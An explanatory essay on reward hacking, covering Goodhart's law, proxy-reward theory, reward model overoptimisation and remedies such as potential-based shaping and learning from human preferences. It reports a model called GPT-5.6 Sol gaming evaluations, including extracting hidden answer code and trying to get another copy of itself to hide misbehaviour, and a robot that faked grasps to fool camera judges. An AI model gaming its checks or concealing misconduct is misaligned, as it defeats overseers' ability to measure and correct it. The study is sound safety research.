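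### Three estimates from the same runs

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

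| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows how much the scoring of cheating matters. A model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these three methods put it below, at and above 40 hours respectively.

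The strictest treatment could also be biased, in either direction. The 11.3-hour estimate would be too low if models could have properly solved some of the tasks they cheated on, and too high if METR missed some cheating and counted it as success. Discarding runs left no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval exceeds five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It believed the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

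### Reading the evaluator

As in the older cases, selection or training acts only on the evaluator's output, so a false pass counts as much as a real one. But while random mutation has to trigger a bug by accident, a language model can read the evaluator's code if it has access to it, or infer how it probably works from the task and error messages. That may explain why Zhang and colleagues saw more exploits when the checking code was visible.

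A language model can also process a statement of what the designer wants. Ofria's organisms had no such statement, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent was explicitly told to leave the markers alone. This ability should make exploits easier to prevent, but it also means that a system can have information that a result is unwanted and still produce it. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Such an instruction is hard to explain unless the model had in some sense registered that people would object.

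METR finds this cautiously reassuring. The model's misbehaviour was fairly overt, and OpenAI detected and reported it, so more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. Evaluators who learn of cheating from a model's written reasoning therefore depend on developers not training that reasoning to look good, and METR credits OpenAI with not doing so.

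### Evaluators for systems that write code

Much of the work on evaluators in 2026 tries to find exploits before a search does. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* criticises the usual practice of waiting for an exploit, removing the result and patching that one verifier, because the same kinds of exploit recur in other tasks. It proposes a loop in which a hacker looks for ways to pass without solving the task and a fixer repairs the verifier, though the loop can only fix exploits that the hacker finds.

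Another approach hides some of the evaluation tasks from the agent. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares the score that an agent can see and improve with its performance on the hidden tasks, across three language models and thousands of runs. A growing gap between the two is a warning sign of reward hacking, although ordinary overfitting to the visible tasks would also produce one.

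Researchers can also inspect the winning programs. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems from Sakana's public archive. If a review classed a kernel as gaming the test or merely calling PyTorch, the researchers rejected it and tried the next fastest, until one passed or no kernels were left. Reviewing kernels only after the search protects the published results, but by then an exploit may already have been used as an example in many prompts.

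People would take too long to review every candidate during the search, so another language model would probably do it. *EvilGenie* found that a language model judge was very good at detecting clear cases of reward hacking, and that adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Ambiguous cases, such as an edit that looks like code cleanup, are likely to be harder to detect.

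## Why stronger search can widen the gap between score and goal

A stronger search tries more candidates, trains for longer or uses a larger network. It usually reaches a higher score, and designers hope it will also come closer to the intended goal. Goodhart's law is the standard reason to doubt that it will come closer to the goal.

The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) credit this wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

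Neither version specifies how bad the result will be. The system may make real progress, but less than its score suggests, or it may get worse at the goal while its score keeps rising. The outcome depends largely on the kind of error in the score and how easily the search can find it.

### Half value and half error

Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of its value (how well it serves the goal) and an independent error. Value and error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The search draws candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

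The sum of value and error has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the best score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Value and error have the same distribution and count equally toward the score, so on average each makes up half of the best score.

| Candidates | Score of the winner | Its value | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|
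| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The larger search is still worth running, because it raises the winner's value from 2.3 to 3.4. But half of every gain in the score is error, so the score exceeds the value by a larger amount as the search grows.

Gao and colleagues give the general formula. When both averages are zero, the expected value of a candidate with score s is

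E[value | score = s] = s · Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

If the error has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, its variance is 9, and on average only a tenth of the score is value. The best of 1,000 candidates then scores about 10.2 and has a value of about 1.0. A higher score still always means a higher expected value, so this kind of error can waste most of the search effort but can't make the search harmful.

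### When the error has heavy tails

An error has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. In an invented example, the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1, so it exceeds 10 in one candidate in 100, 100 in one in 10,000, and 1,000 in one in a million. The value is still standard normal.

Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error is typically around 40, while the largest value is about 3. So the winner is nearly always the candidate with the largest error, whatever its value.

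| Candidates | Typical score of the winner | Its average value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 0.003 |

With ten candidates, the winner's value would average more than 0.5, so the small search picks better candidates than either large search. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's average value rises at first and then falls back almost to zero, the average for a candidate picked at random.

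The million-point bug in Q\*bert looks like an error of this kind, because no amount of skilful play could compete with it.

If instead the value has heavy tails and the error is normal, almost all of the winner's score comes from its value, and a larger search finds much better candidates. Heavy tails are a problem only when the error's tail is heavier than the value's.

In this example the winner is never worse than average, because the error is independent of the value, but real exploits often are. For example, a boat that circles a lagoon to earn extra points can't also do what the designer wanted, which is to finish the race.

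### Whether the exploit or the solution comes first

Real searches start somewhere and build on what they have found, rather than drawing candidates independently, so which strategies they find also depends on how easily they can reach each one.

Suppose a real solution needs five correct choices, each with a 1 in 10 chance, while an exploit needs only two. A random candidate then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a solution and a 1 in 100 chance of being an exploit. A search of 1,000 candidates will find about ten exploits and has a 99% chance of finding no solution. Similarly, returning an empty list is easier than sorting, and growing taller is easier than learning to walk.

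But exploits are not always easier to reach than intended strategies. The hide-and-seek agents learned to chase, hide and build shelters long before they learned to ride on boxes. Only one of the three longer Q\*bert runs found the million-point bug. The evolved boxing program learned to place its punches based on its opponent's position, although nothing in the search favoured that over a fixed routine. Collections of surprising exploits include few such cases, so they probably make exploits seem easier to reach than they usually are.

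If the numbers in the example are swapped, so that exploits are rarer than solutions, a search of 1,000 candidates finds about ten solutions and probably no exploit, so its results are unlikely to reveal the problem. A search of a million also finds about ten exploits, and if they score higher than the solutions, the search selects one of them.

Easy exploits tend to appear early, when the designer is still checking the system, but difficult ones appear only when the search gets stronger, perhaps after months of good behaviour.

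### When raising the score can never hurt

Theoretical work usually calls the score a *proxy* and compares it with a *true reward*, a number that would measure the goal exactly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an increase in the proxy can never reduce the true reward. They call a proxy *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

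J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

Otherwise the proxy is unhackable. J is the average total reward, as before.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values the two rooms more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It gives the robot no reason to clean the kitchen, but it never prefers a plan that the owner thinks is worse.

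That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy tosses a coin and cleans the attic only if it lands heads, while another always cleans the kitchen. The coin-tossing policy gets 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while the kitchen policy gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The worse policy now scores higher on the proxy, and it would even if it cleaned the attic only 1% of the time.

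Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every stochastic policy, meaning every policy that assigns probabilities to actions, then some change of policy will always raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. They assume a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

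The reason is easiest to see for agents that can pick one of two policies at random at the start and then stick with it. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards, another is worst under both, and the agent picks the best one with probability λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both rewards rise steadily. Any other policy π matches this mixture at some λ = α on the true reward and at some λ = β on the proxy. If α is smaller than β, a mixture with λ between them scores higher than π on the true reward and lower on the proxy, so the proxy is hackable. If α is larger, the mixture scores lower on the true reward and higher on the proxy, so the proxy is again hackable. The proxy is therefore unhackable only if α equals β for every policy, and then the two rewards rank all policies identically.

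Considering only policies that do well on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't avoid the problem. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward. The set of all deterministic policies is finite in this setting, so such proxies exist for evolved programs that always take the action with the highest preference, though the designer still has to find one.

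The definition is very strict, because a single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference between them and however unlikely a search is to find them. A proxy also counts as hackable if it merely omits something good. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward leaves climate change out. They add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

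Later papers propose narrower definitions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackability condition clearly too restrictive and argues that a definition should count hacking as having occurred if the true reward falls below a set threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the original definition but applies it to only two policies, the newly trained one and a reference policy. This version is much easier to satisfy, and it still covers what a designer often wants to know, which is whether training made the system worse.

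### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit some of the things people care about. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100.

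Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. The table shows how the system changes from an invented starting point, assuming no quantity can go below zero.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

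At first, the system moves resources from what is plentiful to what is scarce, so everyone benefits. After the midpoint, each further gain in the proxy does more harm than good, and the outcome ends up worse than it was at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general and more pessimistic result. For any fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute, utility eventually falls below any given level. The proof assumes that more of every attribute is better, but that all attributes draw on a shared constraint, and that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. It also assumes that the agent optimizes the proxy fully and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to bring utility below the given level. The trade-offs are guaranteed if each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase further, as it grows.

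The result doesn't apply if the omitted attributes don't compete with the ones in the proxy. For example, if the proxy omits the kitchen, a cleaning robot with plenty of time gets the same score whether or not it cleans the kitchen.

A proxy can also include everything that matters and still give too much weight to an intermediate step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can collect a large reward M at its final goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a reward of M/20 at an intermediate step, the agent earns more per unit of time by staying there. The CoastRunners boat had a similar choice between hitting targets and finishing the race.

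### Why the true reward rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The environment's rules limit which combinations of frequencies are possible, and the possible combinations form a shape with flat sides. Each reward function corresponds to a direction across this shape. Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, and then along that side.

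Suppose a walker wants to get as far north and east as possible, valuing both equally, but is told only to go north. At first, every step north helps. Then the walker reaches a long wall that runs two metres west for every metre north. Following the wall still satisfies the instructions, but each metre north now takes the walker two metres west, so their combined progress north and east falls by one metre.

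Whether the true reward falls depends on the angle between the two directions and on which sides the policy reaches. The true reward is less likely to fall if the angle is small. Further optimisation makes a fall more likely because the policy reaches more sides, and after each one the same amount of movement raises the proxy by less.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew two random reward functions for each environment, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then trained policies on each proxy at increasing levels of optimisation.

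In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. Karwowski and colleagues call this common but not universal, which is a fair description of the results in these environments. However, the rate depends on how they drew the rewards, and a designer's proxy, unlike theirs, is not a random blend. It may match the goal more closely than most of theirs, but its errors may also be where a search can exploit them.

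### Larger networks and abrupt changes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the effect of stronger agents. They built nine faulty proxies across four environments: a traffic simulator, a model of a COVID outbreak, a simulator of blood glucose in diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and also measured the true reward. They made agents stronger mainly by enlarging the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

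For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, the agent's behaviour shifted at a certain network size, and the true reward dropped sharply while the proxy rose.

The clearest case is a car joining a highway. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the proxy measured the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks avoided this slowdown by keeping the car stopped on the ramp.

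An invented example shows why a car that stays on the ramp raises the average speed. If the car merges, all 21 cars drive at 90 kilometres an hour. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 drive at 100, and the average is about 95 even with the stationary car included. But over a ten-kilometre trip, the average journey takes 6.7 minutes if the car merges and 8.6 minutes if it waits and takes an hour to arrive.

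Small networks had found the intended behaviour and only larger ones found the exploit, so tests on small networks would have made the proxy look safe. Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have helped much either. Over 30 test runs of each agent, the two were clearly positively correlated in most settings, including several where the larger networks did worse. A correlation among the runs of one policy doesn't show what will happen when the search moves to a different policy.

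Pan and colleagues also found that giving agents finer control over the cars' acceleration left the proxy roughly constant and lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy penalised jerky flying too lightly. Larger networks did not make this proxy harmful, but longer training did, after both rewards had initially risen.

Some of the five failures depend on what counts as the true reward. In the glucose simulator, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, as the proxy intended. Pan and colleagues count this as misalignment because the treatment used more insulin, and they based the true reward on a patient who wants the lowest expected cost. Many patients would choose the safer treatment. The traffic result is stronger evidence of misalignment, because hardly anyone would want to remain on the ramp.

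With another Riverraid proxy, however, larger networks raised the true reward too. This proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew more skilfully and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored higher. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock ran on.

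Evidence from recent language models fits the idea that stronger agents exploit flaws in their scoring more, but it doesn't show that capability is the cause. GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR detected more cheating than in any other model, differs from earlier models in its training as well as its capability.

### Optimising a learned reward

Developers train many language models using a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a system optimizes for these predictions too strongly. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels and serve as proxies for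 the gold reward.

They optimised each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To measure how far the system had moved from the original language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward:

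Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the optimization method. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve gives the following values.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
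| 24 million | 4.0 | 0.80 |

If the proxy's only fault were an independent normal error, β would be zero and the gold reward would keep rising in a straight line with d, as the value did in the first calculation. Gao and colleagues therefore infer that the fall comes from a different distribution of errors or another mechanism. They expect the main cause to be that optimisation leads to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may still give them higher scores when extra length no longer helps. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it separately.

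Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance.

The size of the language model that wrote the answers made little difference to the gap between proxy and gold reward. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This seems to conflict with the traffic result. Perhaps both language models could already write answers that fool a reward model, whereas only the larger traffic networks could carry out the exploit. Gao and colleagues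 tested only two sizes, so they may have missed a trend.

Later studies have mostly confirmed and extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fitted their results too, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. The problem therefore occurs even without a separate reward model, although the study used GPT-4's judgements as its gold standard, not people's.

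Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy by best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers for each prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached.

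That peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and about 95% when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. Because growth is this slow, extra data adds little protection. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%.

The evidence for the exact form is weaker, because for the smallest proxy plain log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. But the results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root.

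Aouad and colleagues also derive the rule from a model close to the calculation at the start, in which answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards. If K is the limit on KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a prompt, the gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Raising K, the limit on optimisation, allows a larger gain up to a point. Beyond that point, the amount of data limits the gain, and further optimisation can't help and may do harm. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a method that reweights existing answers, but did not train any policies, so it is unclear how well the rule holds for reinforcement learning.

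They describe a closely related analysis, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), in which an agent that optimises over a large set of possible outcomes does catastrophically badly with high probability. Their own bound limits only how much an agent can gain and doesn't predict how much it might lose.

### Why imperfect rewards often work

Almost every reward is imperfect, yet many trained systems do roughly what their designers wanted. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. Pan and colleagues deliberately designed nine faulty proxies, and four of them caused no drop in the true reward as networks grew. Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward never began to fall in about four-fifths of the cases they tried.

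Stopping training too early can also lose reward. Karwowski and colleagues devised a rule that stops training as soon as some true reward within a given angle of the proxy might start to fall. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it also stopped runs in which further training would have helped.

Limited optimisation explains part of the success. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most increases utility at first, as long as the agent stays close to its starting point and doesn't waste resources. This happens in the first half of the recommendation example, where utility rises from 16 to 20. A search may also be too weak to reach an exploit, as with the small traffic networks.

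In other cases, the proxy suits the task. Its errors may be small or bounded, so that no candidate can get the top score through error alone. A high score may also require a skill that serves the goal, as it required survival in Riverraid. Or improving the features the proxy rewards may not worsen the ones it omits.

These explanations are both consistent with good results from a weak search, but they predict different results from a stronger one. If the errors are bounded, or a high score requires the intended skill, the proxy should keep working. If the proxy has worked only because the search stopped early or couldn't reach the exploit, a larger network or a longer run may be enough to make it fail.

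## Repairing the reward, the environment and the selection rule

A designer who finds an unintended strategy can write a different reward, ask people to judge the behaviour, train under more varied conditions, or stop selecting by score. Whether a repair works depends on how the strategy arose, and some repairs make other unintended strategies possible.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

An untrained policy rewarded only for riding a simulated bicycle to a distant place will probably fall over long before it gets there and learn nothing about where to go. *Reward shaping*, an idea from behavioural psychology, adds smaller rewards along the way.

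In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle while riding it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

An invented lap shows why this paid. The bicycle starts 100 metres from the goal and rides in a loop with four legs.

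| Leg | Distance to the goal | Reward for progress only | Reward for any change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 → 90 | +10 | +10 |
| 2 | 90 → 80 | +10 | +10 |
| 3 | 80 → 90 | 0 | −10 |
| 4 | 90 → 100 | 0 | −10 |
| Whole lap | | +20 | 0 |

Riding straight to the goal earns 100 points for progress. Five laps earn as much, and the bicycle can keep going.

The last column is an example of a remedy from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

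F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the table, the potential is minus the distance to the goal and the discount γ is 1, so the bonus is simply the change in potential. On any closed loop from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ back to s₀, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so riding in circles earns nothing.

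With a discount below 1, the bonuses on a single lap no longer cancel exactly. But most of the terms still do, and after T steps the discounted total is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks towards zero as the ride goes on, provided the potentials stay within fixed limits, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting point. The bonuses therefore change every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. For rides that end, the designer has to give the final state a potential of zero, or the first term could favour ending in one place over another.

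Ng and colleagues also prove that any bonus that doesn't come from a potential can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment, and a designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment. They trace several well-known shaping bugs to such bonuses and explain how to build potentials from distances and subgoals.

The guarantee applies to whatever policy was best under the original reward, even a bad one. In the invented boat race described earlier, circling earned 1,000 points and finishing earned 300, both without discounting. Potential-based bonuses would add the same amount to both, so circling would still score 700 points more.

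Whether potential-based shaping would have fixed CoastRunners therefore depends on which account of the reward is right. If the points for hitting targets were a shaping bonus, as Krakovna and colleagues describe them, a potential-based version would have removed the incentive to circle. If they were the game's own points, as OpenAI's original post describes them, they are the original reward, and the theorem implies that adding potential-based shaping would not have removed that incentive.

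The theorem also concerns the best policy, which a search may never find. In a maze, a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal can steer the agent into a dead end next to it. Potential-based bonuses help only methods that give credit to individual moves. They don't help an evolutionary search that ranks candidates by their undiscounted total rewards if every run starts in the same state and ends with a potential of zero, because every candidate's total then changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

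Agents have since become much better at riding bicycles. The agent in *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) follows assigned paths, making full circles, slaloms and lane changes at speeds from 2 to 7 metres per second. It was trained with a curriculum, which moves from easier tasks to harder ones and can guide a learner without any bonus reward.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

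Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of those situations.

In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so she leaves lava out of the reward. When the robot encounters lava, it follows the reward literally and goes straight across.

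The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote for each type of terrain, w the weights she really intended, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each terrain that the robot crosses when it follows w̃ in M̃. Then

P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

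Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written, and β expresses how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible intention:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is what the robot believed before it saw the reward. Alice's environment contains no lava, so the robot crosses none there whichever reward she writes. The intended weight for lava therefore affects neither the exponential nor Z(w), and her reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

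The robot still has to act despite this uncertainty. Suppose it loses 1 point for each step, and the intended weight for lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The robot can take a short route across one lava cell or a longer route around it.

| Route | Lava worth 0, as written | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps, one lava cell | −6 | −16 | +4 | −6 | −16 |
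| 10 steps, no lava | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average crosses the lava, as does one that reads the reward literally. Only a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use worst-case planning, but they point out that it also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a small grid world. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while 5% of the test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In another test, two sensors always agreed during training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The literal robot was drawn to lava that looked like the target to the sensor its reward relied on, while the robot using inverse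 reward design went to the target that both sensors agreed on.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor and received only 50 numbers describing each cell. It still avoided lava when the reward used those numbers directly. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

These environments are simple. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the designer's errors are random. It also has to solve a planning problem for many possible rewards.

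Inverse reward design also depends on knowing which environment the designer had in mind. If the designer of a boat race was thinking of ordinary races, in which hitting targets and finishing go together, the robot stays unsure which of the two matters. But if the robot takes M̃ to be the actual game, with its lagoon, it infers from the formula that circling is evidence of what the designer wanted. Inverse reward design can therefore protect against loopholes that appear in new conditions, but not against one the designer overlooked in the original environment.

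The later *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the robot more evidence of what designers want. Designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them into one. This made the work easier for designers and improved performance. Separate rewards help because each environment can reveal a preference that the others do not.

### Asking people which clip is better

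Some behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without any written reward. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning method trains it to increase a predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better.
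3. A network called the reward predictor learns to give higher totals to the clips that people prefer.

If r̂ is the predicted reward at each step, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(Σ r̂ in clip 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ in clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ in clip 2)]

If the predicted reward totals for two clips are 3 and 2, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%. Training adjusts r̂ to bring these chances closer to people's choices. The method uses several predictors and mostly shows people clips on which the predictors disagree.

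Agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well on simulated robotics tasks as agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers there spent two hours writing a reward for the same task by hand and got a less elegant backflip.

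Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In Enduro, people tended to favour any progress towards passing another car. This worked as a kind of shaping, and the agent beat a standard method trained on the game's real score. In Q\*bert, the agent never learned to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge.

Human judges can close some of the gaps described earlier. The instructions for Q\*bert called jumping off the side of the pyramid "very bad", so a judge would probably have marked down the evolved agent that kept jumping off to bait the snake. The instructions for Seaquest told judges to favour picking up divers, which DQN agents with clipped rewards hardly did.

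Christiano and colleagues also had to keep the reward predictor from learning to use the score display instead of the play itself, so they covered the score with a black area in all seven games. They stopped telling the agent when a life or a game had ended, because that would have revealed information about the task.

A learned reward can still have gaps. In one experiment, a computer used the true score to compare clips of the agent's play, but only clips from the start of training. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and hit the ball back and forth indefinitely, because the reward predictor had captured only part of the reward. New comparisons during training can correct this, because they cover the agent's new behaviour. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* presents this as a safety feature, since a person can notice unwanted behaviour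 and correct it.

Human feedback can correct a reward only if the person can see what is wrong. OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, with people judging it through a camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The judges chose the clips that looked most like a grasp, and the reward predictor learned from those choices.

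If a real grasp and a false one look the same on camera, judges will rate them equally, so collecting more comparisons from the same camera doesn't help. OpenAI fixed the problem in this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the judges to see. The method of learning from their comparisons stayed the same.

The same limit affected the other robotics tasks, whose usual rewards penalise strong forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues dropped this penalty because people can't see those forces in a clip. If a designer wants a robot to move gently, comparing video clips alone may not be enough.

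With human comparisons, the gap between what is rewarded and what the designers intended therefore depends on the judge instead of a formula. This gap is often smaller, because a person can object to behaviour that nobody predicted. But training still raises the predicted reward as far as it can, and the over-optimisation curves described earlier show that raising a learned reward too far can make the behaviour worse.

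### Learned rewards that pick up a cue

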